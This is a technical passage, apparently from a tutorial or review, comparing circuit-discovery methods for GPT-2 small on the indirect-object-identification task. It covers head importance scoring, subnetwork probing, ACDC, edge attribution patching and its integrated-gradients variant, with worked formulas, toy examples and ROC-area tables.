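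To remove many heads together, Michel and colleagues needed an order of removal. They multiplied the output of each head h by a variable ξ, equal to 1 in the normal model and 0 if the head is absent, and asked how sensitive the loss L is to small changes in ξ:

I(h) = mean over x of |∂L(x)/∂ξ| = mean over x of |Att(x) · ∂L(x)/∂Att(x)|

Att(x) is the head's output vector on input x, and the dot denotes the dot product. The two expressions are equal by the chain rule, because a small change in ξ moves the head's output in the direction of Att(x).

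Michel and colleagues could remove up to 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT without a noticeable loss in performance, but performance fell sharply when they removed more. Ranking heads by gradient score also gave a better order of removal than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each head alone.

The score is a linear estimate of how much ablating a component would change the loss. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) had derived the same quantity for image models in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They approximated the loss as a linear function near the component's current output and extrapolated to an output of zero. The predicted change is the output times the gradient, which ignores any curvature in the loss.

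### The adapted score and attribution patching

Conmy and colleagues again made three changes. They replaced the loss with a metric F, such as the logit difference, replaced zero with the corrupted activation, and scored the query, key and value vectors of each head and the output of each MLP, as well as attention head outputs in principle. For a component C and n pairs of prompts, the adapted score is

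I(C) = (1/n) Σ |(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F(x)/∂C(x)|

Suppose a component's output has two entries, with C(x) = (2.0, 1.0) on the clean prompt and C(x′) = (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the logit difference is (0.8, −0.4). The outputs differ by (1.5, −0.5), so the product is 1.5 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 1.4. Corrupting this component should lower the logit difference by about 1.4. The final score is the mean of the product's absolute value on each prompt, and taking the absolute value before averaging matters in the following invented cases.

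| Component | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean of absolute values | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| C | −1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

Component C lowers the logit difference on both prompts, like a negative name mover, yet scores as high as A. So head importance scoring can in principle find negative heads with the logit difference as its metric, which ACDC could not do at any threshold. Component B gets the highest score even though its effects cancel. A head that always favours the first name in the sentence could behave this way, helping on half the prompts and hurting on the other half. Michel and colleagues considered the absolute value crucial because it prevents this kind of cancellation.

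Without the absolute value, the adapted score is attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. In a post from 2023, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, described the method and applied it to the IOI circuit. For small changes,

F after patching ≈ F(x) + (C(x′) − C(x)) · ∂F(x)/∂C(x)

The last term is the predicted effect of the patch, and the adapted importance score is its average size. The remaining difference is that Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run and estimates the effect of restoring a clean activation, while Conmy and colleagues take it on the clean run and estimate the effect of corrupting one. Components can rank differently in the two directions, as they can in activation patching.

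The clean-run version also has a problem with KL divergence. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) points out that the divergence between the full model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient there is also zero. Every component would therefore score zero. Conmy and colleagues still report results for head importance scoring with both KL divergence and the logit difference, but their formula alone doesn't explain how the KL version could rank components. Subnetwork probing avoids this problem because its random gates keep the masked model different from the full model during training.

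### When the linear estimate fails

Gradient-based scoring can miss a component entirely, as it does in the toy model with two redundant heads. The model's output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where a and b are the outputs of the two heads and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When both heads output 1, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, and a small change to either head leaves the model's output at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, so head importance scoring found neither head. The backup name movers make the IOI circuit partly redundant too, but a real head's gradient is seldom exactly zero.

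According to Nanda, attribution patching is a decent approximation for small activations such as head outputs and a poor one for large activations such as the whole residual stream. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways it can miss important components. They recommend using it to choose candidates for exact activation patching, and *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) follows a similar procedure. It ranks 1,600 heads with one backward pass, then uses exact ablation to test the 40 highest-scoring heads for each decision and 16 that score highly overall. It describes the initial ranking as only moderately faithful to the exact effects. Exact tests can remove false positives from such a shortlist, but they can't recover heads that the ranking missed.

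### Normalising by layer

Before ranking components, both the original and the adapted method rescale the scores within each layer. Molchanov and colleagues introduced this step because the scale of raw scores varies with depth. Each score is divided by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer:

normalised score = I(C) / √(sum of I² over the layer)

If two heads in layer 9 have raw scores of 3 and 4 and the layer's other heads have zero, their normalised scores are 0.6 and 0.8. Two heads in layer 2 with raw scores of 0.3 and 0.4 get the same normalised scores, although their estimated effects are ten times smaller.

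Normalising scores within each layer can help early heads, whose raw scores may be low, but it also discards information about which layers matter. The reference circuit has six heads in layer 10 and none in layer 1. If those six had equal scores and the rest of layer 10 had zero, each would get 0.41 after normalisation. The highest-scoring of the 12 heads in layer 1 gets at least 0.29, however small the raw scores are, and could get nearly 1 if the other 11 scores were much smaller. An irrelevant head in layer 1 could therefore outrank every reference head in layer 10.

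Head importance scoring normalises the scores, then keeps the k highest-scoring components. A single ranking therefore gives a circuit for every k, and these circuits trace a complete ROC curve. Subnetwork probing must train a new mask for each value of λ, so its curve usually has fewer points. The pessimistic rule for joining points penalises curves with fewer points.

### From selected nodes to edges

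Both methods select nodes, but the main comparison with ACDC uses edges. Conmy and colleagues converted the selected nodes into edges by counting every edge between two kept nodes. If a method keeps the previous token head 2.2 and the name mover 10.0, its circuit includes the edges from 2.2 to the query, key and value of 10.0. None of these edges is in the reference circuit, where information from 2.2 reaches 10.0 only through other heads.

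Even a perfect selection of nodes would therefore yield wrong edges. Suppose a method keeps only the 26 reference heads with all their inputs, the 12 MLPs, the embeddings and the output. In the graph with 32,923 edges, 1,848 edges connect these nodes. They include all 1,041 reference edges and 807 others, so 44% of the resulting circuit's edges are wrong. Most of the wrong edges are between heads, where the conversion gives 885 edges and the reference has only 124.

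This hardly shows on a ROC curve because so many edges lie outside the reference. The area under the curve would be at least 0.97 even with pessimistic interpolation. The conversion has a larger effect on imperfect selections. Adding one wrong head in layer 6 to the perfect selection adds 106 wrong edges, whereas ACDC could include the same head with only a few. Missing a node also loses all of its edges, since an edge counts only if the method keeps both ends. A method that finds half of the reference nodes will typically find only about a quarter of the reference edges.

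Conmy and colleagues also computed ROC curves over nodes, which they consider fairer to the two pruning methods. For ACDC, they counted the nodes that its edges connect. These curves test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether it finds the connections between them.

The other solution is to train masks on the edges themselves. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues did this in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), using the same hard concrete gates and mixing of clean and corrupted activations. Each component then needs its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream. Edge masks alone had difficulty producing very small circuits, so they added masks on nodes to remove many edges at once. With 200 training examples from a version of IOI with 30 templates, their circuits had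 a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model, compared with 0.92 for ACDC circuits of about the same size.

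## ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring compared on IOI

Conmy and colleagues ran all three methods on the IOI task and scored them against the reference circuit. They varied the objective (KL divergence or logit difference) and the replacement for each removed activation (its value on an ABC sentence, or zero). They computed ROC curves over both edges and nodes for each combination, giving eight comparisons.

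The points on each curve are joined by the pessimistic rule, so an area under the curve below 0.5 doesn't mean a method did worse than chance. Bold marks the highest area in each row of the table.

| Replacement | Objective | Scored over | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | KL divergence | Edges | **0.869** | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Corrupted | KL divergence | Nodes | **0.880** | 0.842 | 0.668 |
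| Corrupted | Logit difference | Edges | 0.589 | 0.707 | **0.836** |
| Corrupted | Logit difference | Nodes | 0.777 | **0.797** | 0.728 |
| Zero | KL divergence | Edges | 0.539 | 0.486 | **0.792** |
| Zero | KL divergence | Nodes | 0.458 | 0.605 | **0.671** |
| Zero | Logit difference | Edges | 0.447 | 0.393 | **0.836** |
| Zero | Logit difference | Nodes | 0.424 | 0.479 | **0.728** |

ACDC comes first only with KL divergence and corrupted activations, the combination that Conmy and colleagues use for their main results. Head importance scoring leads in five of the other six rows. Syed and colleagues' statement that ACDC outperformed the two older methods is therefore true of IOI only in that one setting, where ACDC leads subnetwork probing by only 0.046 on edges and 0.038 on nodes. The table gives a single area for each setting and no measure of variation between runs. Chen and colleagues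 later found that about half the edges of a typical ACDC circuit depend on the order of the heads, so a lead this small might not hold with a different order.

Conmy and colleagues describe the node results as broadly similar to the edge results. That is fair for the first two rows but not for the next two, where head importance scoring goes from first on edges to last on nodes and ACDC rises from 0.589 on edges to 0.777 on nodes. ACDC was apparently much better at finding the right heads than the connections between them when logit difference was its objective.

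### The same methods on other tasks

ACDC's sensitivity to the objective varies by task. On the task where GPT-2 small completes a year with a later one, ACDC's area under the curve for edges fell from 0.853 with KL divergence to 0.461 with probability difference. A run using probability difference still produced ACDC's successful 68-edge circuit for this task, so one well-chosen threshold can give a good circuit even when the overall curve is poor. On the Python documentation task, the objective hardly mattered, with areas of 0.982 and 0.972.

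The comparison also includes two small transformers that a tool called tracr compiled from known programs, so their circuits are known exactly. Averaged over all five tasks, with corrupted activations and the paper's preferred objectives, the edge areas are 0.717 for ACDC, 0.709 for head importance scoring and 0.657 for subnetwork probing, so ACDC's advantage over head importance scoring nearly disappears.

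Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in the course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give a different ranking. They report an average of 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for subnetwork probing, and call ACDC's results relatively poor. Those averages come from an earlier version of the paper, which also had different IOI scores. With zeros and KL divergence, its edge areas were 0.226 for ACDC, 0.702 for subnetwork probing and 0.239 for head importance scoring. Subnetwork probing, then far ahead, comes last in the same setting in the current version.

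### Why logit difference lowers the scores

Changing the objective from KL divergence to logit difference lowered the edge scores of ACDC by 0.280 and subnetwork probing by 0.116. Conmy and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which searching for a high logit difference produces a circuit that performs the task more strongly than the full model.

In early experiments, subnetwork probing with this objective produced circuits with logit differences as large as 20, compared with about 3 for the hand-found circuit. A difference of 20 makes the right name about 485 million times as probable as the wrong one. These circuits did not resemble the hand-found one. ACDC's logit differences never went above 7, which would still make the right name about 1,100 times as probable as the wrong one.

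These measurements show that over-optimisation happened, but not how much of the lower AUC it explains. A direct test would be to limit the logit difference and check whether recovery improves. The closest attempt was the rule that ACDC should match the model's logit difference, but this rule proved unstable.

Over-optimisation most obviously affects the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which ACDC with logit difference never found at any threshold. However, missing them can't account for most of the fall in area under the curve. The two heads have at most 88 of the 1,041 reference edges, counting all their connections to MLPs, embeddings, S-inhibition heads and the output. Missing all 88 lowers the true-positive rate by at most 0.085 at any point on the curve, and so lowers the area by no more than that. The remaining loss of about 0.2 must come from other edges. Some of it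 may come from the many MLP connections in the reference, because ACDC also deletes any of these that reduce the logit difference. The two heads could explain a much larger share of the loss over nodes, which was only 0.103.

Head importance scoring did better with logit difference, by 0.047 on edges and 0.060 on nodes. It uses absolute values, so negative heads can rank highly, and it doesn't search for a circuit with a high logit difference.

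### Why zeros lower them further

With KL divergence as the objective, using zeros instead of corrupted activations reduced ACDC's edge area from 0.869 to 0.539 and subnetwork probing's from 0.823 to 0.486. Conmy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that zeros especially disrupt negative components, which hurt performance. This could explain why circuits on the repeated-text task generally had a lower loss with zeros, even though zeros should do more damage. Disabling those components would improve the circuit's performance but make it a worse guide to how the full model works. Conmy and colleagues also base their recommendation against zeros on Chan and colleagues' argument about unreachable internal states.

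The post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* gives another reason: the type of ablation determines the task the circuit must perform. Ablating a component with ABC sentences preserves the information that a name should come next. Replacing its output with zeros destroys that information, so the circuit must also include whatever produces it. Even a perfect search would therefore find a different circuit from the one Wang and colleagues found with ABC sentences. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as their ACDC circuits were about six times larger with zeros.

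The argument is strongest for KL divergence, because logit difference depends little on whether a circuit predicts a name at all. But ACDC did even worse with zero ablation and logit difference (0.447 on edges), so a change of task can't fully explain the poor results. Over-optimisation probably also lowered that score.

Zeros sometimes work better than corrupted activations as replacements. On both tracr models, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros at any threshold, while corrupted activations gave it edge areas of only 0.679 and 0.200. Almost all the weights and activations in these compiled models are already zero, so setting a component to zero does not put the model in an unusual state. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead replaces a component with the constant that minimizes the model's loss, which gave smaller circuits with lower loss.

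### Why head importance scoring looks so stable

Head importance scoring has edge areas between 0.789 and 0.836 in all four settings, whereas ACDC's range from 0.447 to 0.869. There are several reasons to doubt that head importance scoring's narrower range reflects robustness.

With logit difference, the areas for corrupted activations and for zeros are identical to three decimal places, at 0.836 on edges and 0.728 on nodes. This method's results also match on every other task, and the only entries that differ are those for IOI with KL divergence, by 0.003. This is surprising because the version with zeros multiplies the gradient by a component's whole output, C(x), instead of the difference C(x) − C(x′). A head that outputs the same vector on both prompts scores zero with corrupted activations but may score highly with zeros, so the two rankings and their areas should differ. The most likely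 explanation is that both sets of figures came from the same runs, in which case the table contains no evidence on how head importance scoring responds to zeros.

The results with KL divergence are puzzling for another reason. Syed and colleagues point out that the divergence has zero gradient on the unpatched model. Every component should therefore score zero, yet the table lists areas of 0.789 and 0.668. Conmy and colleagues do not explain how they obtained these. The guide to the released code, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, names the script that generated the data points (`launch_sixteen_heads.py`) but does not specify which gradient it computes.

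The script could still produce a ranking in at least two ways. It could take the gradient on a partly corrupted model, where the divergence is above its minimum. Or the ranking could come from rounding errors, which leave tiny gradients where the exact answer is zero. Normalisation by layer would scale these up to ordinary size, and the order might then mostly reflect how much each component's activation differs between the two prompts. Either would be a different method from the one in the formula, so head importance scoring is more safely judged by its logit-difference results. *EAP-GP*, a 2025 paper, found that zero gradients also impair other gradient-based searches for circuits.

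The way the method converts nodes into edges also raises the edge scores. Suppose a method keeps all the MLPs, the embeddings and the output from the start, then adds whole heads in random order. Most reference edges join a head to an MLP or to the embeddings, so they enter the circuit as soon as that head does. But about 89% of the edges outside the reference join two heads, and these enter only after the method has added both. When half the heads are in, the circuit contains about 51% of the reference edges and 28% of the others.

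Ordering the heads at random gives an area under this curve of about 0.66, compared with about 0.5 when only heads are scored. For a method that selects nodes, the higher baseline makes the best edge score for head importance scoring, 0.836, less impressive. The node scores are also lower, at 0.668 to 0.728. ACDC chooses edges individually, so this conversion doesn't affect its score.

### Searching a scrambled network

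Conmy and colleagues also tested whether the methods report a circuit where none exists, which agreement with the reference circuit can't show. They ran all three methods on the scrambled networks from the previous section, which they call reset networks. In each layer, they shuffled the query, key and value matrices along the head dimension and the biases of each MLP. This breaks the computation but preserves properties such as the average size of the activations at each layer.

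The clearest comparison of the methods comes from the repeated-text task, not from IOI. This task used a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs, whose graph has only 305 edges. Conmy and colleagues used 40 sequences of 300 tokens and measured how well each circuit predicted the second token of a repeated pair. They concluded from this experiment that subnetwork probing and head importance scoring are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding false circuits.

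Atkinson and Prakash write that subnetwork probing and head importance scoring seemingly find circuits in reset networks, while ACDC does not. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because head importance scoring did so only when activations were replaced with zeros.

On IOI and the other tasks with known circuits, the results depended mainly on what replaced the activations of removed edges. With corrupted activations and KL divergence, adding edges brought circuits from the intact networks up to the full model's performance but did not improve performance on the scrambled networks. With corrupted activations and logit difference, performance on the scrambled networks again changed little, but some circuits from the intact networks, especially ACDC's, did the task better than the full model, which is another sign of over-optimisation. With zero activations, the algorithms sometimes failed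 to recover the behaviour from an intact network and sometimes found it in a scrambled one. Conmy and colleagues describe these results for the three algorithms together and do not rank them on IOI.

The control is therefore stronger evidence for using corrupted activations on IOI than for any one method. It also has a weakness as a test for false circuits, because shuffling the queries, keys and values leaves other parts of the network, such as the embeddings, intact. A search could bring the scrambled network's predictions closer to the original's just by removing heads that now add noise, without finding anything like the original mechanism.

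## Edge attribution patching

Head importance scoring ranks nodes, then connects the ones it keeps. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same kind of gradient estimate to each edge separately, so it can keep a head's useful connections and drop the others. The idea comes from attribution patching, which Nanda had pointed out can score the direct path between any pair of components because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) credits Nanda with introducing EAP. In 2023, Syed and colleagues turned the idea into a search algorithm and tested it against circuits found by hand.

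### From a patch to a dot product

Suppose an edge carries the vector e_clean on the clean prompt and e_corr on the corrupted one. Let L(e) be the value of a metric, such as the logit difference, when the model runs on the clean prompt with the edge set to e. Patching the edge changes the metric by L(e_corr) − L(e_clean), and measuring this exactly takes one model run per edge.

A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

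L(e_corr) = L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e + ½ (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ H (e_corr − e_clean) + …

The gradient ∂L/∂e is the slope of the metric at the clean value, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that slope changes. EAP drops everything after the linear term. What remains is the predicted effect of the patch:

attribution score = (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

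As an example, the edge from the S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query input of the name mover 9.9 can be scored using invented vectors with two entries instead of GPT-2 small's 768. Head 8.6 outputs (1.2, 0.5) on the clean prompt and (0.2, 0.9) on the corrupted one, so the difference is (−1.0, 0.4). If the gradient of the logit difference is (0.6, −0.5), the score is (−1.0) × 0.6 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.8. EAP predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.8.

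### Why one backward pass serves every edge

A backward pass gives the gradient at each node's input, but the formula needs a gradient for each edge. The two turn out to be the same. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write an edge patch as

patched input = input − sender's output + sender's corrupted output

The receiving node gets only the sum of its incoming edges. If one edge changes by a small vector, the sum changes by that same vector, whichever edge it was. So for a receiver with input v = e₁ + e₂ + … ,

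∂L/∂e₁ = ∂L/∂e₂ = … = ∂L/∂v

All edges into a receiver share one gradient, and all edges out of a sender share one difference vector. The 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embeddings, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 receivers (432 query, key and value inputs, 12 MLP inputs and the output). Two forward passes give the 157 differences, and one backward pass gives the 445 gradients. Each edge score is then a dot product of two stored vectors.

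The following table adds a second receiver (the query of negative name mover 10.7) and a second sender (head 5.1, which is not in the reference circuit) to the example.

| Sender and its difference vector | To the query of 9.9, gradient (0.6, −0.5) | To the query of 10.7, gradient (−0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6, (−1.0, 0.4) | −0.80 | 0.34 |
| 5.1, (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Scoring edges directly shows that head 8.6 helps the model through one edge and hurts it through the other. A node-level score can't separate these effects, because the gradient at a head's output is the sum of the gradients at all its receivers. If 8.6 had only these two outgoing edges, its node score would be −0.80 + 0.34 = −0.46, which is smaller in magnitude than the score of its stronger edge.

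### Ranking the edges

The full procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the clean prompts and save every node's output. Compute the metric, run one backward pass, and save the gradient at every receiver's input.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every node's output.
3. For each edge, take the dot product of the sender's difference and the receiver's gradient, and add up the results over token positions and prompts.
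4. Take absolute values, sort the edges, and keep the top k.

Step 4 ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, so it can keep an edge whether corrupting it would lower or raise the metric. Ranking by signed score would put helpful edges, whose scores are negative, at one end and harmful edges at the other, so the top k would favour one kind.

The released code for edge attribution patching also differs from head importance scoring in that it sums over prompts before taking the absolute value, rather than taking the absolute value on each prompt. An edge whose effects cancel across prompts therefore scores zero, though it could rank highly under head importance scoring. Which treatment is better depends on whether the circuit should include an edge that affects individual answers but has no average effect on the task.

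EAP scores each edge as if it alone were patched in an otherwise intact model, and it doesn't recompute anything after discarding edges. Unlike ACDC's, its result therefore can't depend on the order in which it visits heads. But scoring edges independently means that two heads that can each do the same job alone may both score low, as in head importance scoring. It also means that the circuit may be disconnected, because the top-k rule can keep an edge while discarding every edge out of its receiver.

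The user still has to choose k, or equivalently a cutoff on the score. Syed and colleagues show circuits with cutoffs of 0.077 for IOI, 0.244 for the Python documentation task and 0.009 for the task where the model completes a year with a later one. The cutoffs differ partly because the tasks use different metrics. The year task uses a difference in probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, who applied EAP to IOI in the recurrent language model Mamba, describe choosing k by sorting the edges by score and using a binary search to find the smallest set that reaches a chosen value of the metric.

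### Why KL divergence doesn't work

As with head importance scoring, EAP can't use KL divergence because the divergence's gradient is zero on the unpatched model, so every edge would score zero.

The patches still affect the KL divergence. Suppose the divergence is 0.04 · t² when an edge has moved a fraction t of the way from its clean to its corrupted value. The full patch raises the divergence by 0.04, ten times ACDC's lower threshold, but EAP's linear estimate is zero because the slope at t = 0 is zero. For KL divergence, the whole effect is in the higher-order terms that EAP drops.

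Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own metric, which for IOI is the logit difference. Using this metric with ACDC produced circuits that had a larger logit difference than the full model and left out the negative name movers. EAP is less prone to both problems, for the same reasons as head importance scoring. Gradients can also be close to zero for reasons unrelated to KL divergence. The integrated-gradients version in the next section addresses this by measuring gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted values.

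### The comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues plotted ROC curves over edges for EAP, ACDC with KL divergence and ACDC with the task's own metric, on three tasks. EAP had the largest area under the curve in the first two panels, and ACDC with KL divergence beat it in the third. Their discussion refers to the panels by letter, but IOI comes first in their list of tasks and in their gallery of circuits, so it is very probably the first panel, where EAP did best. The text doesn't give the areas, so it doesn't show how large EAP's lead was.

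In Conmy and colleagues' IOI results, ACDC had an edge-level ROC AUC of 0.869 with KL divergence but only 0.589 with logit difference. The logit difference version is easy to beat, since even head importance scoring reached 0.836 with that metric. Outperforming the KL divergence version is a stronger result, and a surprising one, because edge attribution patching only approximates the effects that ACDC measures exactly.

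Several possible explanations don't require the approximation to be good. ACDC's result depends partly on the order of the heads. EAP, like head importance scoring, also gives a point on the curve for every k, which would favour it if Syed and colleagues joined the points by the pessimistic rule.

Syed and colleagues conclude that EAP outperforms all previous methods, but for head importance scoring and subnetwork probing they rely on an earlier finding that ACDC outperformed both. On IOI, that finding held in only one of the four settings. EAP and head importance scoring use nearly the same estimate and differ mainly in whether they apply it to edges or nodes, so comparing them directly would have been more informative. Without that comparison, we don't know how much EAP gains on IOI from scoring edges.

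A later rerun conflicts with the 2023 result. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on speeding up ACDC with low-precision arithmetic, reports edge areas on IOI of 0.98 for ordinary ACDC with KL divergence and 0.97 with the task metric, and describes EAP as performing badly. The 0.97 is almost 0.4 higher than the 0.589 in Conmy and colleagues' table. One possible reason is that *PAHQ* measures an edge's importance by the absolute change in the metric, so ACDC would no longer delete every edge whose removal raises the logit difference. Because ACDC's score varies this much between implementations, it is not settled whether EAP or ACDC does better on IOI.

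### The scores on IOI

The distribution of scores is more direct evidence than the curves because it shows where the ranking succeeds. Syed and colleagues found that edges in the reference circuit tend to score further from zero than other edges. Only six edges outside the reference circuit scored below −0.25 or above 0.25. If the scores are in ordinary units of logit difference, 0.25 is about 7% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56.

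An edge with a very large score is therefore almost certain to be in the reference circuit. This result covers only false positives at a strict cutoff, not how many of the 1,041 reference edges lie inside the interval among tens of thousands of others. Syed and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.077, well inside the interval, for the IOI circuit they display.

They also grouped the scores by the class of head that each edge starts from:

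| Edges starting from | Scores | Predicted effect of corrupting them |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Mostly negative | Lower logit difference |
| Negative name movers | Mostly positive | Higher logit difference |
| Previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads | Centred on zero | No consistent direction |

EAP's signs for the name movers and negative name movers match what Wang and colleagues found by hand in 2022, although EAP uses gradients alone and has no information about what the heads do. Because EAP ranks by absolute score, it can include negative name movers in the circuit by the same criterion as name movers, which ACDC with logit difference could not do.

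The four earlier classes are harder to interpret. Name movers write straight to the output, so a single edge can carry most of a name mover's effect. S-inhibition heads act through other heads. In the reference circuit, each S-inhibition head has edges to the queries of 13 name movers of all three kinds, so its effect is divided among at least 13 edges. Some of these should have opposite signs, as in the example with 8.6, because the same signal that helps 9.9 attend to "Mary" also helps 10.7 attend to that name and lower its logit. This arrangement would produce scores centred on zero even if the head is essential.

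Scores centred on zero can still be large. If half the edges in a class score 0.3 and half score −0.3, the class is centred on zero and all of its edges would rank highly. But dividing an effect among many edges makes each one easier to miss, so EAP's ranking should favour heads close to the output.

### How well the scores match real patching

Exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 small required too much compute, so Syed and colleagues checked the EAP approximation on the Python documentation task, which uses a four-layer attention-only model. Across this model's edges, the EAP scores were only weakly related to the exact effects, with an R² of 0.27.

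The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take to suggest that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are. The slope alone isn't enough to show this, because the weak correlation between the two sets of scores would by itself bring it down to about a half. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two scores' standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02. The two sets of scores were therefore almost equally spread out.

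Individual edges provide better evidence of overestimation. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the most extreme score and moved it gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The logit difference rose at first and then levelled off. EAP extends the initial slope in a straight line, so it predicted a larger rise than the small one that occurred. The other outliers they examined, all edges from the embeddings, showed the same shape. Their explanation is that the model never normally receives a weighted average of two embeddings, so it responds unusually to the intermediate values.

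If the problem is confined to the embeddings, it affects few edges on IOI, because the embeddings have at most one edge to each of the 445 receivers, or 1.4% of the graph's edges. But an R² from a four-layer model without MLPs is weak evidence about GPT-2 small, and researchers have since studied the error more generally.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of this error to the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. This term comes mainly from the rest of the network's response to the patch, and the curvature at the patched component hardly predicts it (correlation 0.04). The paper measures reliability by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the linear estimate. In the earlier example, a second-order term of 0.1 on the edge with a score of −0.8 gives a ratio of 0.125, and the corrected estimate of −0.7 leads to the same conclusion.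 A term of −0.05 on the edge with a score of 0.01 gives a ratio of 5 and reverses the sign. Low scores are the easiest to get wrong in relative terms, although an error of 0.05 matters little for an edge far below the cutoff.

Zhang and Wang name IOI in GPT-2 as a case where their analysis predicts low error and attribution patching is already accurate. Their second-order correction still improved the recovery of heads on IOI. Applying it to every edge would lose EAP's main advantage, since the second-order term depends on both the sender's difference and the receiver's Hessian, so edges into the same receiver can't share one calculation.

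*RelP* (2025) is less favourable to attribution patching. It tests eight models on IOI, including GPT-2 small, and finds that an alternative attribution rule consistently correlates better with the effects of exact patching. Both papers score components such as heads, though. Patching an edge is usually a smaller change than patching a whole head, so the linear estimate should be more accurate for edges.

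Exact patching of all 32,491 edges has since become practical. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used it, with 200 examples per circuit, to check results first obtained with EAP and its integrated-gradients version. The paper searched for circuits using IOI prompts, sequence-continuation prompts, and an even mixture of the two. Under exact patching, the sequence circuit had a faithfulness of −0.15 on IOI, while the mixture circuit reached 0.84. The circuits ranked in the same order under all three methods. This agreement supports conclusions drawn from whole circuits, but it doesn't test whether EAP ranks individual edges correctly.

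### Running ACDC on what is left

Because EAP overestimates some edges, Syed and colleagues suggest using it first to remove the lowest-scoring edges, then using ACDC to test the rest by exact patching. The code accepts a different metric for each stage, so EAP can use the logit difference and ACDC can use KL divergence.

On the Python documentation task, this combination had a better balance of true and false positives than EAP alone. The plot doesn't show that it recovers a circuit better than ACDC on the full graph, because it compares the combination only with EAP. For IOI, the code includes counts of the tests ACDC still had to run after a first stage that ranked edges by signed scores. The count falls from 2,960 at a cutoff of 0.005 to 113 at 0.15. A full ACDC run tests each of about 32,900 edges once.

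The first-stage cutoff matters more than these counts suggest, because ACDC can remove an embedding edge that EAP overrated but can't restore an S-inhibition edge that EAP discarded. A loose first cutoff is safer, but it leaves ACDC more edges to test. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also ran EAP before ACDC on Mamba, using EAP to select connections between whole layers and ACDC to search a finer graph of the parts inside those layers.

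## Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

EAP measures every gradient at a single point, the clean prompt. If the metric is flat at that point, an edge scores close to zero even when fully corrupting it would change the output a lot. To address this, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. *CircuitKIT* recommends this method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), as the default.

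### When the gradient is flat

Suppose the metric is min(1, 2t), where t runs from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean prompt. The metric rises with a slope of 2 until t = 0.5 and then stays at 1. It falls by 1 from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, but its slope at the clean end is 0, so EAP predicts no change.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output, averages the slope along the whole path. With five steps, it measures the slope at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1:

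(2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.8

The true change is 1, and the estimate approaches 1 as the number of steps grows.

The toy model with two redundant heads behaves the same way. Its output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which equals min(1, 2t) when both heads' outputs go from 0 to 1 together. Each head contributes half the slope, so averaging over five steps gives each a score of 0.4. Head importance scoring gave both heads zero, as would exact patching of one head at a time. EAP-IG can therefore detect redundant components that exact patching misses, because it moves the whole input towards the corrupted prompt instead of changing one component in an intact model.

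### The score

The EAP-IG score of an edge from sender u to receiver v is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ, summed over k = 1, …, m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, z and z′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and L is the loss, the metric multiplied by −1. EAP-IG uses the same difference vector as EAP but replaces the gradient on the clean prompt with the average gradient over m blends of the two prompts.

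For IOI, Hanna and colleagues corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, replacing "John" with a third name such as "Sally". At step k = 2 of m = 5, the embedding at that word is 40% "John" and 60% "Sally", and all other embeddings are unchanged. Full corruption lowers the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.80 to 0.03.

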